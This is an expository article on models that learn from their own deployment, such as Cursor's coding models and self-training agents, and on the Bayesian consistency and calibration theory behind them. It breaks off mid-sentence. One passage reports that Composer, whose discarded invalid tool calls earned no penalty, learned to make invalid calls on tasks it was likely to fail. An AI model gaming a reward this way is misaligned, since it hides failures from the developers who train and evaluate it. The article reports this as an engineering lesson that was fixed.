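# Calibration and Consistency of Models That Keep Learning from Their Own Deployment

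## How a model comes to learn from its own deployment

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit data. Developers usually train a model on data they have already gathered, release it, and keep the weights fixed while people use it. Some models continue to learn after release from deployment feedback, which is data that software records while the model is in use and that developers then use to update it. The model's own outputs help to produce these data. Textbook statistics mostly assumes that the learner does not influence the source of its observations, so its guarantees do not automatically apply to these models.

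A model that keeps learning from its own deployment is consistent if its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen; for example, about 80% of the events to which it gives a probability of 80% should occur. A model can have either property without the other.

### The loop

Learning from deployment runs in a cycle.

1. The model gives an output, such as an answer, a forecast or a few lines of code.
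2. Something happens. A user accepts the code, a program crashes, or nobody reacts at all.
3. Software keeps a record of some part of this.
4. A training procedure updates the model on the record.
5. The developer deploys the updated model, and its outputs start the next cycle.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, repeats this cycle several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process for Composer, the company's coding model. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from sessions with the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, the numbers that reinforcement learning is designed to increase. Training then adjusts all the model's weights, and the company tests the new version for regressions and deploys it if the results are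 good. Each cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because it keeps the data almost entirely "on-policy", meaning that the version being trained is the one that produced the data.

The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Real-time training made the model's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both figures measure usefulness, so a model could improve on them while its confidence in its own code became less accurate.

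### Four ways for outputs to enter the record

A model's output can determine which outcomes are recorded. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that Tab, Cursor's older system, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows the prediction only when its confidence is high enough. When Tab withholds a suggestion, the programmer can't accept or reject it, so no outcome is recorded. A version of Tab trained with online RL made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes mean that accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% for the same number of requests. Nearly all of the gain in acceptance rate came from no longer showing certain suggestions, and the record has no outcomes for those.

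Record-keeping can also determine which examples a model learns from. Composer often has to call tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor's engineers at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Training then pushed Composer towards invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

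An output can also change the outcome itself. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends thousands of drivers down it, the road can jam. The app's record of travel times is complete and accurate, but its own forecast caused the traffic. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues make the same point about AI systems in general: people react to a system's output when they produce its next input, and a system may choose its next input directly, as when it picks which tool to call.

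A model's output can also become its training label. If a model gets a mathematics problem wrong and its answer goes into the next training set as the target, training raises the probability of the same mistake. This happens even if nobody reacted to the answer and nothing in the world changed.

Finally, the signal can be a user's reaction to an output. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified reward for Tab: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the best policy is to show it exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%. The reward depends on whether users accept a suggestion, and a tired programmer may accept a plausible line with a bug in it.

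Real systems mix these. Tab selects which suggestions to show and trains on programmers' reactions to them, and the suggestions presumably also change what programmers type next.

### How far deployed systems learn this way

The largest models still learn slowly from their own deployment. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), published in January, describes how developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. Conversations don't change the weights until the developer trains and releases another version. Later evidence from the same year fits that account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), on 6 August OpenAI put new versions of its models into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding product, so two fixed snapshots of the same model were in use at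 once. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), from November, still treats frozen models as the norm.

Freezing a model does not remove the loop, though. A developer who collects feedback on one version and trains the next version on it still goes through all five steps, but over months. Cursor moves through them faster. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next step.

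Many products that seem to learn from their users rely on a memory instead of changing the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish systems by where the adaptation is stored: in the text of the current session, in an external store that lasts across sessions, or in the weights. They find that the first two are widely used and the third is mostly limited to research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the difference matters in practice because an operator can delete a bad document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from weights.

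A model can also learn from its deployment by writing to a memory while its weights stay fixed. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave a frozen model a store of short written rules and tested it on 97 simulated banking-service tasks, four trials each. After each conversation, the model was told whether it had succeeded and wrote down a lesson. This feedback alone raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and showing it the correct actions after a failure raised the rate to 2.6 times the baseline. To guard against the model's own errors, nothing enters the store until the model is told whether it succeeded, and after a failure without a correction it may record only what to avoid.

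Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter survey of the field, counts more than 20 startups built around some version of the loop. It predicts that memories and revised instructions will spread first because they are easy to inspect and reverse. It suggests, more tentatively, that routine weight updates will begin where volume is high and feedback is clear. Cursor's case fits this second prediction.

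Research systems go further. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains an agent, a language model that acts through tools, online from whatever follows each action, such as a user's reply, a correction or a tool's output. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a 27-billion-parameter model diagnoses its own failures and edits its weights directly, without a training run. This raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the base model unchanged and storing what the agent learns in memory, on the grounds that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

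Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, built a loop in which the model writes its own lessons and then trains on them, without rewards or human labels. The deployed model plays a text game, and software stores the moves and the game's replies. The same model reads these transcripts one after another and accumulates notes on what might help in other games. The researchers then take two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays frozen and reads the notes. The student sees only the situation in the game and writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each successive token towards the teacher's. After enough steps, the student behaves as if the notes were in its prompt. It then plays the games again to start the next round.

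They tried it on Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and weren't told the rules. Notes alone raised the pass rate until they crowded the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. Training the notes into the weights raised the pass rate above that level, and more rounds raised it further on 128 held-out maps. By the third round on Frozen Lake, the smallest model's responses were about 70% of their original length.

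Here the model trains on its own outputs, and there is no answer key for checking its notes. The notes can be tested only against the game's feedback, which shows whether a move was legal, hit a wall or ended in a hole. A wrong lesson that reaches the weights can show up as lost games in the next round. It is much less clear that a wrong lesson about a user's medical question, for example, would be corrected in any similar way.

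### Posterior, prediction and divergence

Whether a loop of this kind teaches a model the truth is a question about how probabilities change with data. The standard account is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. When data $D$ arrive, it multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales so that the total is one:

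$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The result is the posterior. For example, a learner might consider two hypotheses about a programmer, that she accepts 30% of suggestions or that she accepts 60%, and give each a prior probability of one half. She then accepts three of the first four suggestions. That sequence has probability $0.3^3 \times 0.7 = 0.0189$ under the lower rate and $0.6^3 \times 0.4 = 0.0864$ under the higher one, so the posterior probability is 0.18 for the lower rate and 0.82 for the higher. The predictive distribution averages the hypotheses' forecasts with these weights, so the chance that she accepts the next suggestion is $0.18 \times 0.3 + 0.82 \times 0.6$, or about 55%.

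Posterior consistency means that the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis as data grow. How fast this happens depends on how different the hypotheses' forecasts are, and the usual measure of that is the KL divergence, the expected loss in log-probability from using one distribution, $Q$, when another, $P$, is true:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the true acceptance rate is 60% and the forecast is 30%, it is 0.192 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.184, so the order matters. Dong and colleagues put the student's distribution first and the teacher's second, which penalises the student most for giving probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns very little.

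### Calibration, coverage and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability $p$, the event happens in a share $p$ of them. With finite data one has to group cases of similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

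where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.07, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the upper two bins. The absolute value keeps overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another. The two can still cancel within a bin, so the ECE depends somewhat on the bin boundaries.

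When the answer is a quantity, a model may state an interval instead of a probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval, or more generally a set of candidate answers, contains the true answer. Split conformal prediction can reach a chosen coverage with any model, however accurate. The method sets aside $n$ cases that the model did not train on and computes the size of the model's error on each. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, it takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error, then adds it to and subtracts it from each new forecast to get the interval. With 99 held-out journeys and a target of 90%, that is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 minutes, a forecast of 40 minutes becomes an interval from 28 to 52 minutes.

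This guarantee assumes that the new journey is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. The new journey's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee is an average over journeys, so the intervals may cover easy trips too often and hard ones too rarely. A forecast that redirects traffic can also break exchangeability, and the guarantee may then fail.

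A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. This derivation assumes that $q$ is fixed. If the report changes $q$, honest reporting may no longer give the best expected score.

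Tab's simplified reward instead rewards the right decision about whether to show a suggestion. A model that confuses a 30% chance of acceptance with a 90% chance makes the same decision in both cases, because both exceed the 25% threshold. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab forms some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, or at least of whether it exceeds 25%, and leave it to the optimiser to produce that estimate.

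### Calibrated without learning, learning without calibration

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Now suppose the barometer falls on one day in five, and it rains on 90% of those days and 15% of the others. A second forecaster who reads the barometer and announces 90% or 15% is perfectly calibrated too. The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters, at 0.21 for the constant forecast and 0.12 for the other.

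Discrimination is how well confidence ranks cases where the event happens above cases where it does not. For a model's answers, this means ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen rainy day received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting half. The constant forecast scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the barometer forecast scores about 0.79. Another century of records would not help the first forecaster, who considers only hypotheses in which every day has the same chance of rain, none of which is true. A forecaster can therefore have a low ECE without having learned anything about individual cases.

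A learner can also be consistent but badly calibrated. If the programmer's true acceptance rate is 60% and the learner starts with 99% of its prior on the wrong hypothesis of 30%, its first forecast is about 30%, half the true rate. The prior puts the log-odds $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and each suggestion shifts them towards the truth by 0.192 on average, the KL divergence computed above. The two hypotheses therefore become equally likely after about 24 suggestions. The learner is badly calibrated over that stretch, but it is consistent because its posterior settles on 60% with more data.

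## What Bayesian updating guarantees when the model is right

The learner at the end of the last section put 99% of its prior on the wrong acceptance rate and still recovered, because it gave the true rate the other 1%. In statistics, a model is a set of hypotheses like these two, and it is right if one of them describes the process that produces the data. Statisticians have proved separate guarantees for the posterior, forecasts and intervals of a Bayesian learner whose model is right. Some of these guarantees hold only with probability one under the learner's own probability distribution.

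### The recursive rule

A learner in deployment gets its data in instalments. After each observation $x_n$, a Bayesian learner uses the posterior from the previous step as its new prior:

$$P(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{P(x_n \mid h, x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\;P(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})}{P(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})}$$

Updating on each observation in turn gives the same result as updating once on all the data. After repeated updates, the numerator is the original prior $P(h)$ times the factors $P(x_1 \mid h)\,P(x_2 \mid h, x_1)\cdots$, whose product is $P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h)$. The denominators likewise multiply to $P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, which gives Bayes' theorem for all the data.

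If the observations are independent given the hypothesis, each factor simplifies to $P(x_n \mid h)$, and the learner can discard old data and keep only the posterior. If the learner's earlier outputs influence later observations, the factors must include that influence too.

Suppose a learner considers every acceptance rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. An acceptance multiplies the density by $\theta$ and a rejection multiplies it by $1-\theta$, so the posterior is another Beta distribution with one added to $a$ or to $b$. The predictive probability of an acceptance is the mean, $a/(a+b)$. Starting from the uniform prior, $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, four suggestions might go like this:

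| Suggestion | Forecast of acceptance | Programmer's reaction | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | accepts | Beta(2, 1) |
| 2 | 2/3 | accepts | Beta(3, 1) |
| 3 | 3/4 | rejects | Beta(3, 2) |
| 4 | 3/5 | accepts | Beta(4, 2) |

The forecast for the fifth suggestion is 4/6, or about 67%. A learner who saw all four reactions at once would multiply the uniform prior by $\theta^3(1-\theta)$ and also arrive at $\mathrm{Beta}(4,2)$. After $r$ acceptances in $n$ suggestions, the forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$.

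### The forecast as a martingale

The learner can work out where its forecast might go next. From 2/3, an acceptance would raise it to 5/7 and a rejection would lower it to 4/7. The learner gives these a probability of 2/3 and 1/3, so the expected next forecast is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{14}{21} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The forecast is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. The same holds for the posterior probability of any hypothesis:

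$$\sum_x P(x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,P(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_n,x) = P(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

A learner who expected the next observation to raise its forecast would already have reason to raise it now.

This expectation uses the learner's own probabilities. If the programmer's true rate is 60%, the average next forecast is $0.6 \times 5/7 + 0.4 \times 4/7$, or 65.7%, below the current 66.7%. Someone who knew that rate would expect the forecast to drift towards it.

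A martingale that stays between two bounds, as a probability does, converges with probability one. To see why, treat the forecast as the fair price of a bet. If it swung between 40% and 60% forever, a trader could keep making money by buying low and selling high, but trading at fair prices yields no expected profit.

### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob used martingales in 1949 to prove a general theorem about consistency. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution $P_\theta$ and that different values of $\theta$ give different distributions, along with some technical conditions. Under these assumptions, the posterior is consistent for every $\theta$ in some set that has prior probability one.

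The proof treats $\theta$ as a draw from the learner's prior and the data as draws from $P_\theta$. The posterior probability of any region is then a martingale, so it converges to the region's probability given the infinite record. That record determines $\theta$, because the share of observations in any set $A$ converges to $P_\theta(A)$ by the law of large numbers, and these limits identify $P_\theta$, which identifies $\theta$. The posterior probability of a region therefore converges to one if the region contains $\theta$ and to zero if it doesn't. This holds with probability one over the draws of $\theta$ and the data, so it holds for almost every $\theta$ under the prior.

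The last phrase is the theorem's weakness. A learner that puts its whole prior on a single value satisfies the theorem but is consistent only if that value is true. Miller responds that, with finitely many parameters, a prior density that is positive everywhere limits the failures to a set of zero volume. Miller concedes that the theorem can't be used to determine whether a particular value belongs to that set.

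How much the exceptions to Doob's result matter depends on what the prior represents. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, calls the result completely satisfactory if the parameter is drawn at random from a known probability distribution. If the parameter is fixed and the prior is only a convenient way to calculate estimates, one needs to know where the exceptions are.

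For a coin or a die, the exceptions are easy to find. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) note in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that a learner tossing a coin is consistent exactly when its prior gives positive probability to every interval around the true rate. The uniform prior on acceptance rates meets this condition whatever the true rate is.

### Freedman's counterexample and Schwartz's conditions

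The same test fails once there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose each observation is a positive whole number drawn from a geometric distribution, in which each number is a fixed fraction as probable as the one before. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. When the data come from that distribution, the posterior still converges to the wrong one, the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

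This is possible because a neighbourhood here restricts the probabilities of only finitely many numbers. A hypothesis can match the truth on the first thousand numbers but give far too little probability to larger ones. When a larger number appears, that hypothesis loses most of its weight to others that fit the common numbers badly but give the rare ones more probability.

Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, found conditions that rule this out. Let $\theta_0$ be the true value, and again assume independent draws.

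- **Prior mass near the truth.** Within every neighbourhood of $\theta_0$, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below $\varepsilon$.
- **Tests.** For every neighbourhood $V$ of $\theta_0$, there is a rule that reads the data and decides between $\theta_0$ and the hypotheses outside $V$. Its chance of error goes to zero as data grow, uniformly over those hypotheses.

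The posterior probability of everything outside $V$ then goes to zero, with probability one when $\theta_0$ generates the data. The proof writes that probability as a ratio, where $\Pi$ is the prior:

$$\Pi(V^c \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{\int_{V^c} \prod_i \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_i)}\, d\Pi(\theta)}{\int \prod_i \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_i)}\, d\Pi(\theta)}$$

Hypotheses within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in KL divergence give each observation a log-probability that is, on average, less than $\varepsilon$ below its log-probability under the truth. The denominator is therefore eventually at least a constant times $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.

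Schwartz bounds the numerator by taking a block of observations long enough for the test's error to be below 1/8, running the test on one block after another and averaging the results. The chance of a misleading average falls exponentially with the number of blocks, which Schwartz uses to show that the numerator is eventually below $e^{-cn}$ for some $c > 0$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ smaller than $c$ makes the ratio go to zero. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) points out that this approach, unlike Doob's theorem, leaves no unidentified set of exceptions.

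Schwartz also gave an example of a prior that fails with only one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1/2. At $\theta = 0$ the data are uniform between 0 and 1. For a small positive $\theta$ they are almost uniform, except that outcomes below $\theta$ are extremely improbable. If the truth is $\theta = 0$, the KL divergence from it therefore grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 0, even though the distributions become nearly identical. The posterior does not settle on the truth if the prior density vanishes exponentially fast near 0. It does under a uniform prior, even though the KL condition fails there too, so the condition, though sufficient for consistency, is not necessary.

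### Priors that statisticians had actually proposed

Freedman designed the 1963 prior so that it would fail, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would ever use such a prior. Their 1986 paper therefore examined a prior from the applied literature. Each observation is an unknown centre $\theta$ plus a random error from an unknown distribution that is symmetric about zero. The learner puts a normal prior on the centre and a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior over whole distributions, on the error distribution. The Dirichlet prior is built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

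For some smooth error distributions, the estimate does not converge. If the true centre is 0, the estimate from a large sample is near some wrong value $\gamma$ with probability close to one half, and near $-\gamma$ otherwise. The ordinary mean and median both converge to the true centre.

In these cases the learner behaves as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve, so it favours the $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\log[1+(x-\theta)^2]$. Suppose for simplicity that the observations fall at $-2$ and $2$ equally often. The average is $\log 5$ at the true centre but only $\log 4$ at $\pm\sqrt{3}$, so each observation multiplies the odds against the centre by about 1.25. The learner favours whichever of the two wrong values is on the side with more observations, even if the surplus is slight. Diaconis and Freedman smooth these two points into a density with its highest peak at the centre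 and a lower peak on each side.

The Dirichlet prior gives positive probability to every open set around the truth, even though it draws discrete distributions with probability one and the true density is smooth. This is Diaconis and Freedman's answer to the possible objection that the truth is not in the model. They add that any prior of this kind gives zero probability to each particular distribution, so a critic can always find some feature afterwards that sets a troublesome case apart.

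Some priors are reliable even when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For whole numbers, one can break a random fraction off a stick of length one and use the length of that piece as the probability of 1, then break a random fraction off the remainder for 2, and so on. Freedman showed that priors of this type are consistent at every distribution. Yet in a topological sense, most combinations of prior and truth are inconsistent when there are infinitely many outcomes. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), examples of inconsistency convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods could not give reliable results for such problems, while Schwartz's theorem gained attention only slowly.

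### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts rather than parameters. Let two learners hold probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over an infinite sequence of observations. Suppose that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that any event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. Then, according to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, their forecasts of the entire future merge with probability one under $Q$, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event goes to zero.

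The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ assign to the record so far. Under $P$, this ratio is a martingale and converges to the ratio for the whole infinite record. The ratio for the future given the past is the ratio for the whole record divided by the ratio for the record so far, so it approaches one.

If $Q$ is the true process, the theorem gives a condition under which a learner's forecasts become correct. A learner that assigns the true process a prior probability of 1% meets this condition, because no event's true probability can then be more than 100 times the probability the learner assigns to it. The observations need not be independent, so in principle the theorem covers data that depend on the learner's outputs, as long as one of the learner's hypotheses describes that dependence correctly.

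The condition is strict enough to exclude a learner with a uniform prior on the acceptance rate. If the true rate is 60%, the long-run share of acceptances is certain to be exactly 60%, yet the learner gives that event probability zero. Its forecast of the next reaction still converges to 60%, but its forecast of the whole infinite future does not merge with the truth.

The forecasts of two learners with different but everywhere positive prior densities merge. If one starts from $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ and the other from $\mathrm{Beta}(8,2)$, their first forecasts are 50% and 80%. After 600 acceptances in 1,000 suggestions, they are 60.0% and 60.2%. Diaconis and Freedman show that, under mild continuity conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when a learner with any other prior assigns probability 1 to their forecasts merging in a weaker sense. This weaker merging doesn't require agreement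 on events such as the long-run share taking an exact value.

### Coverage and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem

A consistent posterior can still be too narrow or off-centre with finite data, so consistency does not guarantee calibrated intervals. If the true parameter is drawn from the learner's prior, a 90% posterior interval contains it with probability 90%, as Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction* explains. This holds for any amount of data, but only on average over the prior, so coverage for a particular true value may differ from 90%.

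The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers a fixed true value $\theta_0$ when there is plenty of data. The textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* gives a version for independent draws and a fixed, finite number of parameters. The probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameters, and the data must carry information about each of them. Tests like Schwartz's must exist, and the prior needs a continuous, positive density around $\theta_0$. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution:

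$$\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\; \tfrac{1}{n} I^{-1}\right)$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, and $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. In repeated samples, $\hat\theta_n$ varies around $\theta_0$ with this same variance. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains $\theta_0$ in about 95% of samples.

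The proof magnifies the region around $\theta_0$ by $\sqrt{n}$. At that scale the prior is nearly flat and cancels out, and the log-likelihood is close to a parabola, so the posterior is approximately normal. The tests ensure that little posterior probability lies outside this region.

The programmer accepted 240 of 400 suggestions, which updates a uniform prior to $\mathrm{Beta}(241,161)$, with a mean of 60.0% and a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. The normal approximation gives the same figures to one decimal place, and the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%.

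With infinitely many parameters, the posterior can be consistent while its intervals cover the truth too rarely. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) studies a common prior over distributions with many distinct outcomes. For some true distributions, the posterior's bias shrinks more slowly than its intervals, which narrow at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a small simulation, coverage could become arbitrarily low. The paper proposes a correction that removes the bias.

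### Dawid's calibration theorem

These results concern what a learner comes to believe, while Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked whether its forecasts are calibrated. On each day $i$, a forecaster gives a probability $\tilde Y_i$ to an event, such as rain tomorrow, and then learns the outcome $Y_i$, which is 1 or 0. The forecaster computes each probability by conditioning one fixed joint distribution on everything known so far.

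To test the forecaster, someone picks a set of days. The choice may use anything known when the forecast is made, including the forecast itself, but not the outcome. Let $p_k$ be the share of chosen days up to day $k$ on which the event happened, and let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on those days. If the selection never ends, then with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution,

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0.$$

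Choosing the days with forecasts near 30% gives ordinary calibration, while choosing the days after rain tests whether the forecaster uses yesterday's weather properly. The theorem also covers intervals, since the event can be that tomorrow's temperature falls inside a 75% interval.

The proof again uses a martingale. Given what the forecaster knows, each error $Y_i - \tilde Y_i$ has expected value zero. Dawid divides the error on each chosen day by the number of days chosen so far and adds up the results. This sum is a martingale with variance at most $\tfrac14(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \cdots) = \pi^2/24$ (where $\pi$ here is the usual constant), so it converges. A standard lemma then implies that the average error on those days goes to zero.

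The theorem describes only what the forecaster expects, so it holds even if the observations are dependent or the model is wrong. If the true distribution is one of the hypotheses, the parameter can be estimated consistently, and the prior covers all the parameter's values, then under weak conditions the forecasts are actually calibrated.

The theorem requires the forecaster to learn the outcomes as it forecasts. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, for events whose order carries no information, a forecaster who never sees outcomes expects to be calibrated only if it treats the events as independent. Suppose the learner with the uniform prior makes 100 suggestions and sees no reactions. It forecasts 50% every time, but it assigns equal probability to every total from 0 to 100 acceptances. It therefore expects to be miscalibrated but cannot predict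 in which direction.

Deployment can break both requirements. Cursor's Tab gets no outcome for a suggestion it withholds. When Cursor's engineers discarded Composer's invalid tool calls, they selected examples by outcome, which Dawid's theorem does not allow.

### Certain by its own lights

Doob's theorem guarantees consistency with probability one under the prior, and Dawid's guarantees calibration with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution. Dawid found his result troubling because he thought no realistic forecaster would be so sure of being calibrated. If each day a forecaster gives a median for tomorrow's temperature, and over many days 80% of temperatures turn out higher, it must still give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run.

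Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment printed with the article, that a forecaster with a full joint distribution has already decided how it would respond to every possible run of data, including this one. No finite run determines what happens in the limit, so Kadane saw no general reason to abandon the distribution. He also stressed that coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability, is a very mild requirement. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

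In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) turned the worry into an argument against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. In the example, a learner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite string could continue periodically or not. Belot calls a learner open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further data would raise its probability for "periodic" to at least one half and other data would lower it below one half.

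An adversary can defeat any open-minded learner by showing it digits that push its probability above one half, then digits that push the probability back below, and so on forever. The learner changes its mind infinitely often and never reaches the truth. Belot proves that such sequences are typical in a topological sense, meaning that all other sequences form a negligibly small set by a standard definition. Yet the learner gives the defeating sequences a total probability of zero, so a Bayesian cannot admit that the learner might fail. Non-Bayesian methods also fail on this problem, but their users can admit the possibility.

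Belot rejects two ways out. The first is to dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that all experience is a dream. Belot replies that the data in this problem eventually rule out every false sequence, which is not true of such fantasies. The second is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot replies that someone observing a possibly chaotic physical system could reasonably think no finite record would settle whether its behaviour is periodic.

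Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument does not work against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. Countable additivity is the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities, and the convergence theorems rely on it. A Bayesian who accepts the rule only for finite lists can consistently give a positive probability to never reaching the truth, but can no longer use the usual proofs that learning succeeds.

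Other critics object to the topological standard because requiring a prior to take every topologically typical set seriously would force extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) answer that Belot never endorsed such a strong requirement. They defend a version of the complaint modelled on the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti's objection to making countable additivity compulsory. In this version, Bayesianism is at fault because it forbids a modesty that rationality should at least permit.

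Belot's result does not show that learners often fail, because a topologically typical sequence need not be probable. The result matters more when the data can respond to the learner. Belot notes that every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated if it snows exactly on the days when the forecast of snow is below 50%. Weather does not respond to forecasts this way, but traffic can, because drivers may crowd onto a road that is forecast to be clear. Online recalibration methods address such sequences without assuming that any model is right.

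Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for a constructed forecasting system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users never regarded it as infallible, so they can modify or discard it once its forecasts clearly conflict with what happens. Dawid recommended that people treat their own probabilities just as tentatively, but warned that the revised forecasts were not guaranteed to be better calibrated.

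## What happens when no hypothesis in the model is true

A forecasting system's predictions can keep conflicting with what happens because its model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, considers this a bigger problem than a poor prior when a model has finitely many parameters. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not reduce the effect of misspecification, even though the learner usually still becomes certain of some conclusion.

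### Where the posterior settles

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution $P_0$. The posterior log-odds between two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, are

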